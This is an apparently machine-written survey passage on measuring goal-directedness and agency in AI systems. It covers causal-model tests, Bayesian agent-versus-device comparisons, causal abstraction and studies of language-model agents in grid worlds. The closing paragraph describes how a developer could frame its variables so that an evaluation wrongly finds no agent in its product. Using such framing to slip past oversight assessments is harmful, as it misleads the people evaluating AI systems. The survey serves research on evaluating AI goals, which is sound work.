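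They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

The researchers state the goal in the prompt, so they cannot choose a utility afterwards to fit the behaviour. If the goal were constant, the measure would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

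In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square. It made optimal moves less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers conclude that behavioural tests need support from evidence about a model's internal representations.

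Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, come closer to MacDermott and colleagues' approach. They fitted a noisy-choice model to 3,194 moves by the same language model in a grid with a key and a door. The fitted values depended on the language model's internal activations, and the researchers tested them on moves they had not used for fitting. The values predicted 29.2 per cent of moves when the researchers forced the language model to move before reasoning, and 45.2 per cent after it had reasoned. Guessing among four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time.

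A utility that merely restates the moves used to fit it does badly when tested on new moves. In this test, the values fitted before reasoning explain very little. The values fitted after reasoning do better but still get more than half of the moves wrong. Even so, the language model may have a goal that these fitted values don't capture.

### Agent or device

Random guessing is a weak rival, because a system can be far from random without having a goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore compare goals with rules that map inputs directly to outputs. They call a system described by such a rule a device. Their observer starts with equal confidence in the two kinds of description and applies Bayes' rule:

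P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each probability is an average over many descriptions of that kind. An agent description consists of a goal and an error rate. The agent usually picks an action that is best for the goal, and if several are tied for best, each is equally likely. The error rate is the probability that it picks one of the other actions instead.

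They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. Each agent description gave the triangle the goal of reaching one of the balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. There are 24 such combinations and four moves, which gives about 10¹⁴ possible deterministic rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. When it moved purely at random, neither kind of description fitted well, and the probability of a device was 0.92.

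On another trip, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the device description was far better. Once the researchers allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent description was better by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Which description is better therefore depends on how much freedom each kind has. Orseau and colleagues think it also depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can apply each kind of explanation.

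### Two objections to the comparison

Kenton and colleagues object that the comparison fails when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because the policy is then so short that mentioning a goal cannot shorten it. They also object that the comparison uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it may wrongly classify a stone as an agent if the stone's behaviour happens to be optimal.

Applying the formulas to the mouse shows that the objection about short policies is correct for a single setting. Take an agent whose only goal is cheese, and a device with a separate, unknown probability of going right in each setting. If the mouse makes T choices and T₊ of them are the best for getting cheese, the agent description gives the whole sequence a probability of

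1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T₊)],

where C(T, T₊) is the number of ways to choose T₊ items out of T. In a single setting, the device description gives exactly the same probability. The odds stay even however often the mouse runs.

With several settings, the two descriptions give the same behaviour different probabilities, because the agent description uses one error rate for all the settings and the device description uses a separate probability for each. If the cheese-seeking mouse runs once in each of the four settings, the agent description gives its choices a probability of 1/5 and the device description gives them 1/16. With ten runs in each setting, the probabilities are 1/41 and 1/14,641, so the odds favour an agent by about 357 to 1. For the clockwork mouse, one run in each setting gives 1/30 and 1/16, which slightly favours a device, and ten runs in each favour a device overwhelmingly. The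 objection therefore weakens as the number of settings and runs increases.

This reply is limited if the observer considers every device that a computer program can describe. Some of those devices work out which action best serves a goal and then take it. Orseau and colleagues note that the program for such a device is longer than a description of the goal by at most a fixed amount, the length of a general-purpose planner. If the planner took 20 bits, an agent description could never be favoured over a device description by much more than a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem for simplicity. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run.

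The objection about the stone also holds for a single setting. Suppose the stone could have had any of ten sizes and has the one that best blocks the pipe. The probability of this is 1/2 under the agent description, because the error rate is unknown, and 1/10 under the device description, so the odds favour an agent by 5 to 1.

But an observer using Bayes' rule can also include what the stone does when someone changes the pipe. If there are five pipes, each best blocked by a different size of stone, the stone fits only one, and the odds shift to about 2 to 1 in favour of a device. The odds are about 100 to 1 against the agent description when it is compared with a device description that ignores the pipe. The objection therefore applies to the data that Orseau and colleagues used, not to their method of comparison. If nobody can change the pipe or knows what would happen if they did, the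 stone remains a false positive.

### The tests side by side

The table applies the tests to four systems. For the stone, the goal is to reduce the flow. For both mice, it is to get the cheese, and for the coin, it is to land the same way as the original. To keep the numbers comparable, the stone has two possible sizes and there are two pipes. Each size blocks its matching pipe equally well. The top three rows allow any utility.

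| Test | Stone | Clockwork mouse | Cheese-seeking mouse | Copied coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to some utility | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Behaviour also differs between settings | no | no | yes | yes |
| Terminal edge into its mechanism | no | no | yes | no |
| Maximum-entropy score, one setting | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Maximum-entropy score, all settings | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
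| Agent or device, one setting | even | even | even | even |
| Agent or device, all settings | device | device | agent | agent |

Both predictive tests can separate the stone and the clockwork mouse from the cheese-seeking mouse with data from all settings, but neither can with data from only one. The copied coin still passes both tests, though the evidence for an agent is weak in the comparison with a device. If someone tosses the coin 100 times in each of two settings and it lands on the original's likelier side 90 times in each, the odds are about 9 to 1 in favour of an agent.

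The search for terminal edges is the only test that picks out the cheese-seeking mouse and nothing else. It succeeds with the copied coin because it uses an experiment the other tests lack, cutting a variable's effects to see whether it still responds. This makes it the best of these tests where such experiments are possible. But its result depends on Assumption 3, because every cut leaves the agent with nothing to choose between.

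### How ties are broken

A system with constant utility is indifferent between its options in every setting, so its predicted behaviour depends entirely on the model of rationality's assumptions about ties.

Constant utility predicts nothing under the best-response relation of Jørgensen and colleagues, which leaves ties open. Under the fixed order of Assumption 3, it predicts unchanging behaviour, and under maximum entropy, it predicts that the system takes every action equally often. So the remark that constant utility makes no informative predictions holds for best response with ties left open, but not for every model of rationality.

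Even so, neither the fixed order nor maximum entropy gives constant utility much explanatory value. Under the fixed order, constant utility implies that behaviour will not change, but the order determines what that behaviour is. If a clockwork mouse that goes right has constant utility, its order must rank going right first, which is hardly different from wanting to go right. Under maximum entropy, constant utility gives the same predictions that someone would make if they knew nothing about the system.

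Best response and noisy choice also differ in what happens as preferences weaken. Suppose the cheese is worth k to the mouse, and k shrinks towards zero. Under best response, the mouse behaves the same way for every positive k, and at zero any behaviour is allowed. Under noisy choice with a fixed amount of noise, the mouse's preference for the better direction fades gradually until it chooses each direction half the time. Random behaviour is therefore what very weak preferences lead to, which is a better reason than convenience to expect it from an indifferent system. MacDermott and colleagues' score loses this advantage because it adjusts κ to make up for a small k, so the cheese-seeking mouse scores 0.69 for any positive k and zero when k is zero.

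Ties also matter for systems with real goals, since two routes to the same place are often equally short. Arghal and colleagues compare their language model with an optimal policy that splits ties evenly. A model that always took the same one of two equally good moves would make no mistakes, but it would differ from this policy by 0.31 bits on their divergence measure, which has a maximum of 1.

An experiment by Arghal and colleagues gives some evidence about how a real system breaks ties. They built grids with two equally short paths to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. They interpret this as a bias towards the key, though the model may have favoured that path partly for other reasons. If they are right, the model's choice between equally good paths depends on something irrelevant to its assigned goal, so it neither splits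 ties evenly nor follows a fixed order regardless of its surroundings.

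## How the verdict depends on the variables and the level of description

The tests in the previous sections assume a causal model. To build one, someone has to decide which variables to include, which of them are mechanisms, and how finely to describe them. These decisions can change which systems count as agents.

### Including the process that made the system

Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it would not respond if someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed a different thermostat. The thermostat and its design process together therefore adapt, so the combination does count as an agent.

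Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. After training, the policy is frozen, so it usually won't respond if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. The training process is therefore an agent by their definition, but the policy it produces generally isn't.

The clockwork mouse and the cheese-seeking mouse could be the same animal, described without its training in the first case and with it in the second. Suppose someone trains a mouse with p = 0.75 and q = 0.9 until it always goes right, and then prevents it from learning anything more. The mouse will still go right if p or q changes after training, like the clockwork mouse. But if p or q changes before training, it will learn to go in whichever direction is better, like the cheese-seeking mouse.

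Both descriptions are correct, but someone who wants to predict what the trained mouse will do in a new maze should leave the training out, while someone who plans to train more mice should include it. Kenton and colleagues think that a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the agent, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

The same reasoning extends to evolution. Ryan Carey, commenting on an online summary by Kenton and colleagues, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved differently, so he traced the reflex to a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He suggested reserving the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt by themselves. Humans would qualify because they can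 adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't.

Some distinction of this kind is necessary. If a mason cuts a stone to fit a pipe, the stone and the mason together adapt to the width of the pipe, but only because the mason does. Including a system's creator in the description can show where the system's fit to a goal came from, but it doesn't show that the system itself can adapt.

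### Leaving variables out

Leaving a variable out of a model can change the labels of its neighbours. According to Kenton and colleagues, if the model omits a utility variable, their search for terminal edges labels that variable's direct causes as utilities. If the model omits a decision, the search labels the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions.

In their example, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is made, and the thermometer determines whether a reading is correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the reading is a utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if temperature had a different scale. If the modeller omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller instead omits the correctness of the reading, the thermometer becomes the utility, and the designer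 appears to want a particular kind of thermometer.

These results are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism differs between the models. The mechanism is the rule builders use to turn a blueprint into a thermometer when the model includes the blueprint. When the model omits it, the mechanism is the distribution of thermometers they produce, which also depends on the designer's choices.

Something similar happens if we leave the cheese out of the model and keep q at 0.9. The mouse heads right when p is 0.75 and left when p is 0.25, so it appears to want to be on the right-hand square. That description predicts its behaviour perfectly as long as nobody moves the cheese.

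MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result for their maximum-entropy score. If a decision affects a target only through certain intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for some utility over those variables as for any utility over the target. One such utility gives each intermediate outcome the expected utility of what follows from it. At q = 0.9, for example, the right-hand square is worth 0.9 and the left-hand square 0.1. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without measuring it, but may mistake a means to that goal for the goal itself.

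Leaving out a variable can even make a system count as an agent. A mouse with a frozen policy might read p and q from a dial, then go right if both numbers are above 0.5 or both are below it, and left otherwise. If the model includes the reading as an object variable that directly causes the mouse's choice, the mouse's policy is the same in every setting, so the mouse is not a non-trivial agent. If the model omits the dial, the mouse's policy changes with p and q and always gives it the best chance of the cheese, so the mouse is a non-trivial agent that wants the cheese.

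The dial example is new, but it resembles real systems, such as a language model with frozen weights that reads a description of its surroundings.

In another comment on the summary by Kenton and colleagues, Zac Kenton said he expected the presence of agency to be robust to coarse-graining, meaning the use of fewer or less detailed variables, but not the number of agents or the labels. He had no results on this, and the dial is a counterexample. With the dial in the model, the search finds no decision, because the mouse's rule never changes and the dial would still show p and q even if nobody read it. Without the dial, the mouse responds to q but stops once p is 0.5, so the search finds a terminal edge and labels the mouse's choice a decision.

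### The line between object variables and mechanisms

The dial changes the verdict because the definition treats a response to an observed object variable differently from a response to a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing in the formalism determines which variables are mechanisms. In their example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and then moves. One can draw this as an ordinary causal model or as one with mechanism variables. They regard the two as essentially the same model, but the search for terminal edges finds an agent only in the one with mechanism variables.

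MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their score for ordinary causal models, but the score still depends on the choice of variables. It may be misleadingly low if the analyst doesn't measure what the system is pursuing, and it may change if the analyst records an outcome as yes or no instead of on a finer scale. They therefore interpret the score as the evidence a given set of variables provides.

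Carey raised a broader objection in his comment. Applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing what counts as its policy, and whether anything that shapes that policy represents the effects of the system's actions. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. In his view, the definition shows more about how hard it is to identify agents than about how to identify them.

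Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on dividing the variables, but he pointed to an appendix in which Kenton and colleagues derive the division from repetition. A program repeatedly chooses a lever and receives a payout. The derivation has three steps:

1. Draw two rounds, each with a lever, a payout and their mechanisms. The policy in round two depends on the lever and payout in round one.
2. Remove the lever and payout of round one. The policy in round two now depends directly on the payout mechanism of round one.
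3. Merge the payout mechanisms of the two rounds into one variable, and do the same with the policies. Observing the merged policy means observing it in round two, and intervening on it means setting it in both rounds.

The resulting model has an arrow from the payout mechanism to the policy. The search then labels the lever a decision and the payout a utility, although nobody chose these labels in advance.

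This is a good answer for systems that learn over many similar rounds, because repetition leaves the modeller less freedom. The modeller only has to say what happens in each round, but still has to decide what counts as a round. For example, a chess player may change plan after one surprising move, which is adaptation within a game but not between games. Repetition also doesn't settle cases where a decision may happen only once, such as whether to sell a family home.

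### When a coarse model is faithful

If different sets of variables lead to different verdicts, it helps to know which simplified models are acceptable. Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction to decide this. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a coarse model correctly represents a finer one.

Each variable in the coarse model stands for one or more variables in the fine model. No fine variable belongs to two groups, but the coarse model may leave some out. A function τ translates the values of the fine object variables into coarse values, and a function ω translates interventions on the fine mechanisms into interventions on the coarse ones. The coarse model is faithful if, for every intervention y that has a translation,

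P_fine(τ(V) | y) = P_coarse(V* | ω(y)),

where V stands for the fine object variables and V* for the coarse ones. In other words, one can intervene in the fine model and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and then use the coarse model, and the probabilities will be the same. They must also agree when nobody intervenes.

For example, suppose that a person's weight depends on what they eat only through the number of calories. A model that replaces grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein with calories is then faithful for predicting weight. Swapping 9 grams of carbohydrate for 4 grams of fat makes no difference to weight, because each contains 36 calories. But the swap may well affect blood sugar, and a model that contains only calories could not represent that effect.

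Jørgensen and colleagues call an abstraction strong if each possible coarse intervention has at least one fine intervention that translates into it. This prevents the coarse model from including settings that nothing in the fine model could bring about.

### Why fixed parts do not make an adaptive whole

Jørgensen and colleagues use this definition to show when agency cannot emerge at a higher level. Suppose a coarse variable S* stands for a group of parts in the fine model, each with an independent mechanism. Suppose also that the translation never merges different values of the direct causes of S*. Then S* is not a non-trivial agent in any strong abstraction, whatever its utility.

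The proof compares any two settings for S*:

1. Because the abstraction is strong, some fine intervention corresponds to each setting.
2. The parts have independent mechanisms, so neither intervention changes how they respond to their causes. The distribution of the parts given those causes is the same under both interventions.
3. The value of S* depends only on the values of the parts. Since the translation merges no values of the causes, knowing the coarse causes is as informative as knowing the fine ones. The distribution of S* given its coarse causes is therefore also the same under both interventions.
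4. Because the coarse model is faithful, it gives S* these same conditional distributions. S* behaves alike in both settings, so it cannot meet the difference requirement.

Under these conditions, a thousand clockwork mice cannot make up an adaptive colony, however complicated their combined behaviour looks.

Merging two values of a variable can make a fixed rule count as an agent. For example, a turnstile opens for staff (Z = a) but stays shut for visitors (Z = b) and when nobody is there (Z = c), so its state S copies whether Z = a. This rule never changes. If a and b are merged, the model records only whether somebody is there. When staff make up 90 per cent of arrivals on weekdays but 10 per cent at weekends, the turnstile opens for those same shares of arrivals. The conditional distribution of S given the merged variable now differs between settings, so S counts as a non-trivial agent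 with constant utility.

The stricter no-overlap condition requires two settings whose best responses have no policy in common, and it still excludes the turnstile. Opening for some arrivals and not for others can be a best response only if opening and staying shut have equal utility when somebody is there. In that case, the same policies are best in every setting.

Step 2 also requires the coarse model to keep every direct cause of the parts, except causes within the group itself. The proposition doesn't state this condition, but it is correct once the condition is added. Without it, the mouse with the dial is a counterexample. The mouse's policy is fixed, and leaving out the dial merges no causes, because the mouse's choice then has no causes in the coarse model. That model correctly predicts what the mouse will do for every p and q, yet it contains a non-trivial agent that wants the cheese.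 The no-overlap condition doesn't rule this case out, because the mouse satisfies it.

The proposition also does not cover parts that do adapt. Suppose one mouse always takes the better route to the cheese and another always takes the worse one. They go in opposite directions in each of the four settings, so exactly one of them goes to the right each time. If the coarse model includes only the number of mice that go to the right, it contains no adaptive behaviour, although both mice adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues describe their result as a first example and leave a more complete theory to later work.

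### Two parts that form one agent

Adaptive parts can also form an agent with a goal that none of them has. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for a simple actor-critic system. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and its utility is highest when the prediction matches the actual reward. The actor chooses an action, and its utility is the reward the critic predicts for that action. Neither part has the actual reward as its utility.

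Suppose the actor can pull one of two levers. The left lever turns on a lamp with probability 0.2 and the right lever with probability 0.8. The system receives a reward with probability 0.9 if the lamp is on and 0.1 if it is off. The expected reward is therefore

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

for the left lever and 0.74 for the right. The critic's best response is to predict exactly these numbers, and the actor pulls the right lever. If someone swaps the two reward probabilities, the critic swaps its predictions and the actor pulls the left lever.

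In the fine model, a setting for the actor also fixes the critic's predictions. If the rewards swap but the predictions stay the same, the actor keeps pulling the right lever, so it isn't maximising the actual reward. The coarse model leaves out the critic and includes only the lever, the lamp and the reward. Its settings fix only how the lamp and the reward work, so the critic's predictions can still change in response.

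The proof first shows that the coarse model is a strong abstraction. The remaining variables have the same values and interventions in both models. In the fine model, the critic works out each lever's expected reward and the actor picks the lever with the higher one. In the coarse model, a single agent makes the same comparison directly. Both models therefore predict the same choice for all probabilities. That choice always maximises expected reward, so the coarse agent's utility is the reward.

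This resolves a puzzle about reading a system's incentives from a causal graph. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano had questioned one method for doing so. In one apparently reasonable graph of the actor-critic system, only the critic is an agent, and the method implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, though intuitively it clearly is. Kenton and colleagues found two agents in the full system and suggested a single-agent model as a less detailed alternative. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this model is faithful.

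The coarse model has no critic, so it can't predict the effects of tampering with one. If someone made the critic overrate the left lever, the actor would pull that lever, which can't be predicted from the lamp and the reward alone. Anyone concerned about such tampering needs the model with two agents.

Whether two agents with the same goal form a collective agent also depends on how they reason. Jørgensen and colleagues consider the earlier pair of players, who share a payoff that is highest when both choose option 1, and ask whether one agent that chooses for both would be a faithful abstraction. Under best response it would not, because the players can get stuck at option 0, where neither gains by switching alone, while a single agent would always choose option 1 for both. If both players instead reason as first movers, each expecting the other to adapt, they also choose option 1 and the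 abstraction is faithful.

### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested in a simulation whether countries behave like agents. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The researchers intervened by lowering a for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

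The fine model computes an outcome in which the citizens of every country respond to what the other countries do. The coarse model leaves out citizens and treats each country as an agent with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². A neural network learned to translate interventions on citizens into changes in the countries' utilities. It was trained on 1,000 interventions and tested on 500 new ones, against a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels that occur without intervention.

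The experiment used three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make it worthwhile to report them honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under the random dictator rule, it picks one citizen at random and follows that person's preferences. The errors below are averages over the test interventions, added up across the five countries.

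| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The result for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves is unsurprising, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of exactly the form assumed for the country. The coarse model is therefore exact, and the remaining error comes from estimating it. Median voting had no such guarantee. Treating countries as agents failed the test under the random dictator rule, where it gave worse predictions than ignoring the interventions.

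However, the reason for the failure has little to do with agency. If α = A/B and δ = D/B, a country's pollution in equilibrium is

q = α/2 − δQ.

Any pollution levels are an equilibrium if α = 2(q + δQ) for each country. The network could compute each α from the interventions on all 1,000 citizens, so in principle it could fit any voting rule whose outcome depends only on the interventions. But the outcome of the random dictator rule also depends on who is picked, which the network wasn't given. If the model included the dictators' identities, it could be exact, because each country would maximise its own dictator's utility.

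A stricter test would let α depend only on a country's own citizens. An intervention abroad could then affect the country only by changing total pollution, and q would have to fall along a straight line as Q rose. This is true under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves. Under median voting, the line can change whenever a different citizen becomes the median voter, so the country would only approximately be an agent. It would also help to compare the model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming that countries have utilities.

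### Whether the choice of variables is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of arbitrary commitments made by whoever describes the system. They argue that each of four properties an agent needs depends on such a commitment. One is individuality, which depends on where the boundary between the agent and its environment is drawn, and there are usually many plausible places to draw it. Another is being the source of one's own actions, which they argue depends on the choice of variables, adapting a point by Kenton and colleagues.

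Rajcic and Søgaard similarly argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. One of their reasons is that a goal can always be described in more detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later.

Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, but they acknowledge that the classifiers may have been inadequate. A failure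 on the raw weights of small artificial networks is also weak evidence about other methods or larger systems.

The best reply to both papers is that a verdict can be relative to a choice of variables and still be objective. Once we have fixed the variables, the settings and the rationality relation, anyone who checks the four settings will get the same answer about whether the mouse's choices fit a love of cheese. Speed is relative in a similar way. A passenger may be at rest relative to a train and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the ground. Speed is still objective, because there is a rule for converting between the two descriptions.

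Causal abstraction is a partial counterpart to that rule. It determines when a coarse model is faithful to a fine one, so it rules out some choices of variables as mistakes. It also explains how the actor-critic system can be two agents in one model and a single agent in another. But it doesn't select a single correct model. Both models of the actor-critic system are acceptable, and so are the models of the mouse with and without its dial. Choosing between acceptable models requires knowing which interventions matter, so the choice depends on a purpose but isn't arbitrary.

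Experiments can partly answer the objection about detail. Swapping the pieces of cheese tests whether the mouse wants this piece or any piece, and feeding the mouse first tests whether it is only hungry. Each result narrows down the goal, though some finer distinctions will always remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, if researchers state their modelling assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate.

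Stating the assumptions matters most when someone has an interest in the verdict. A company that wanted to report that its product contained no agent could describe only the frozen policy and classify every input to the policy as an object variable. Every statement in its report could be true, and the product could still pursue a goal whenever its surroundings changed.
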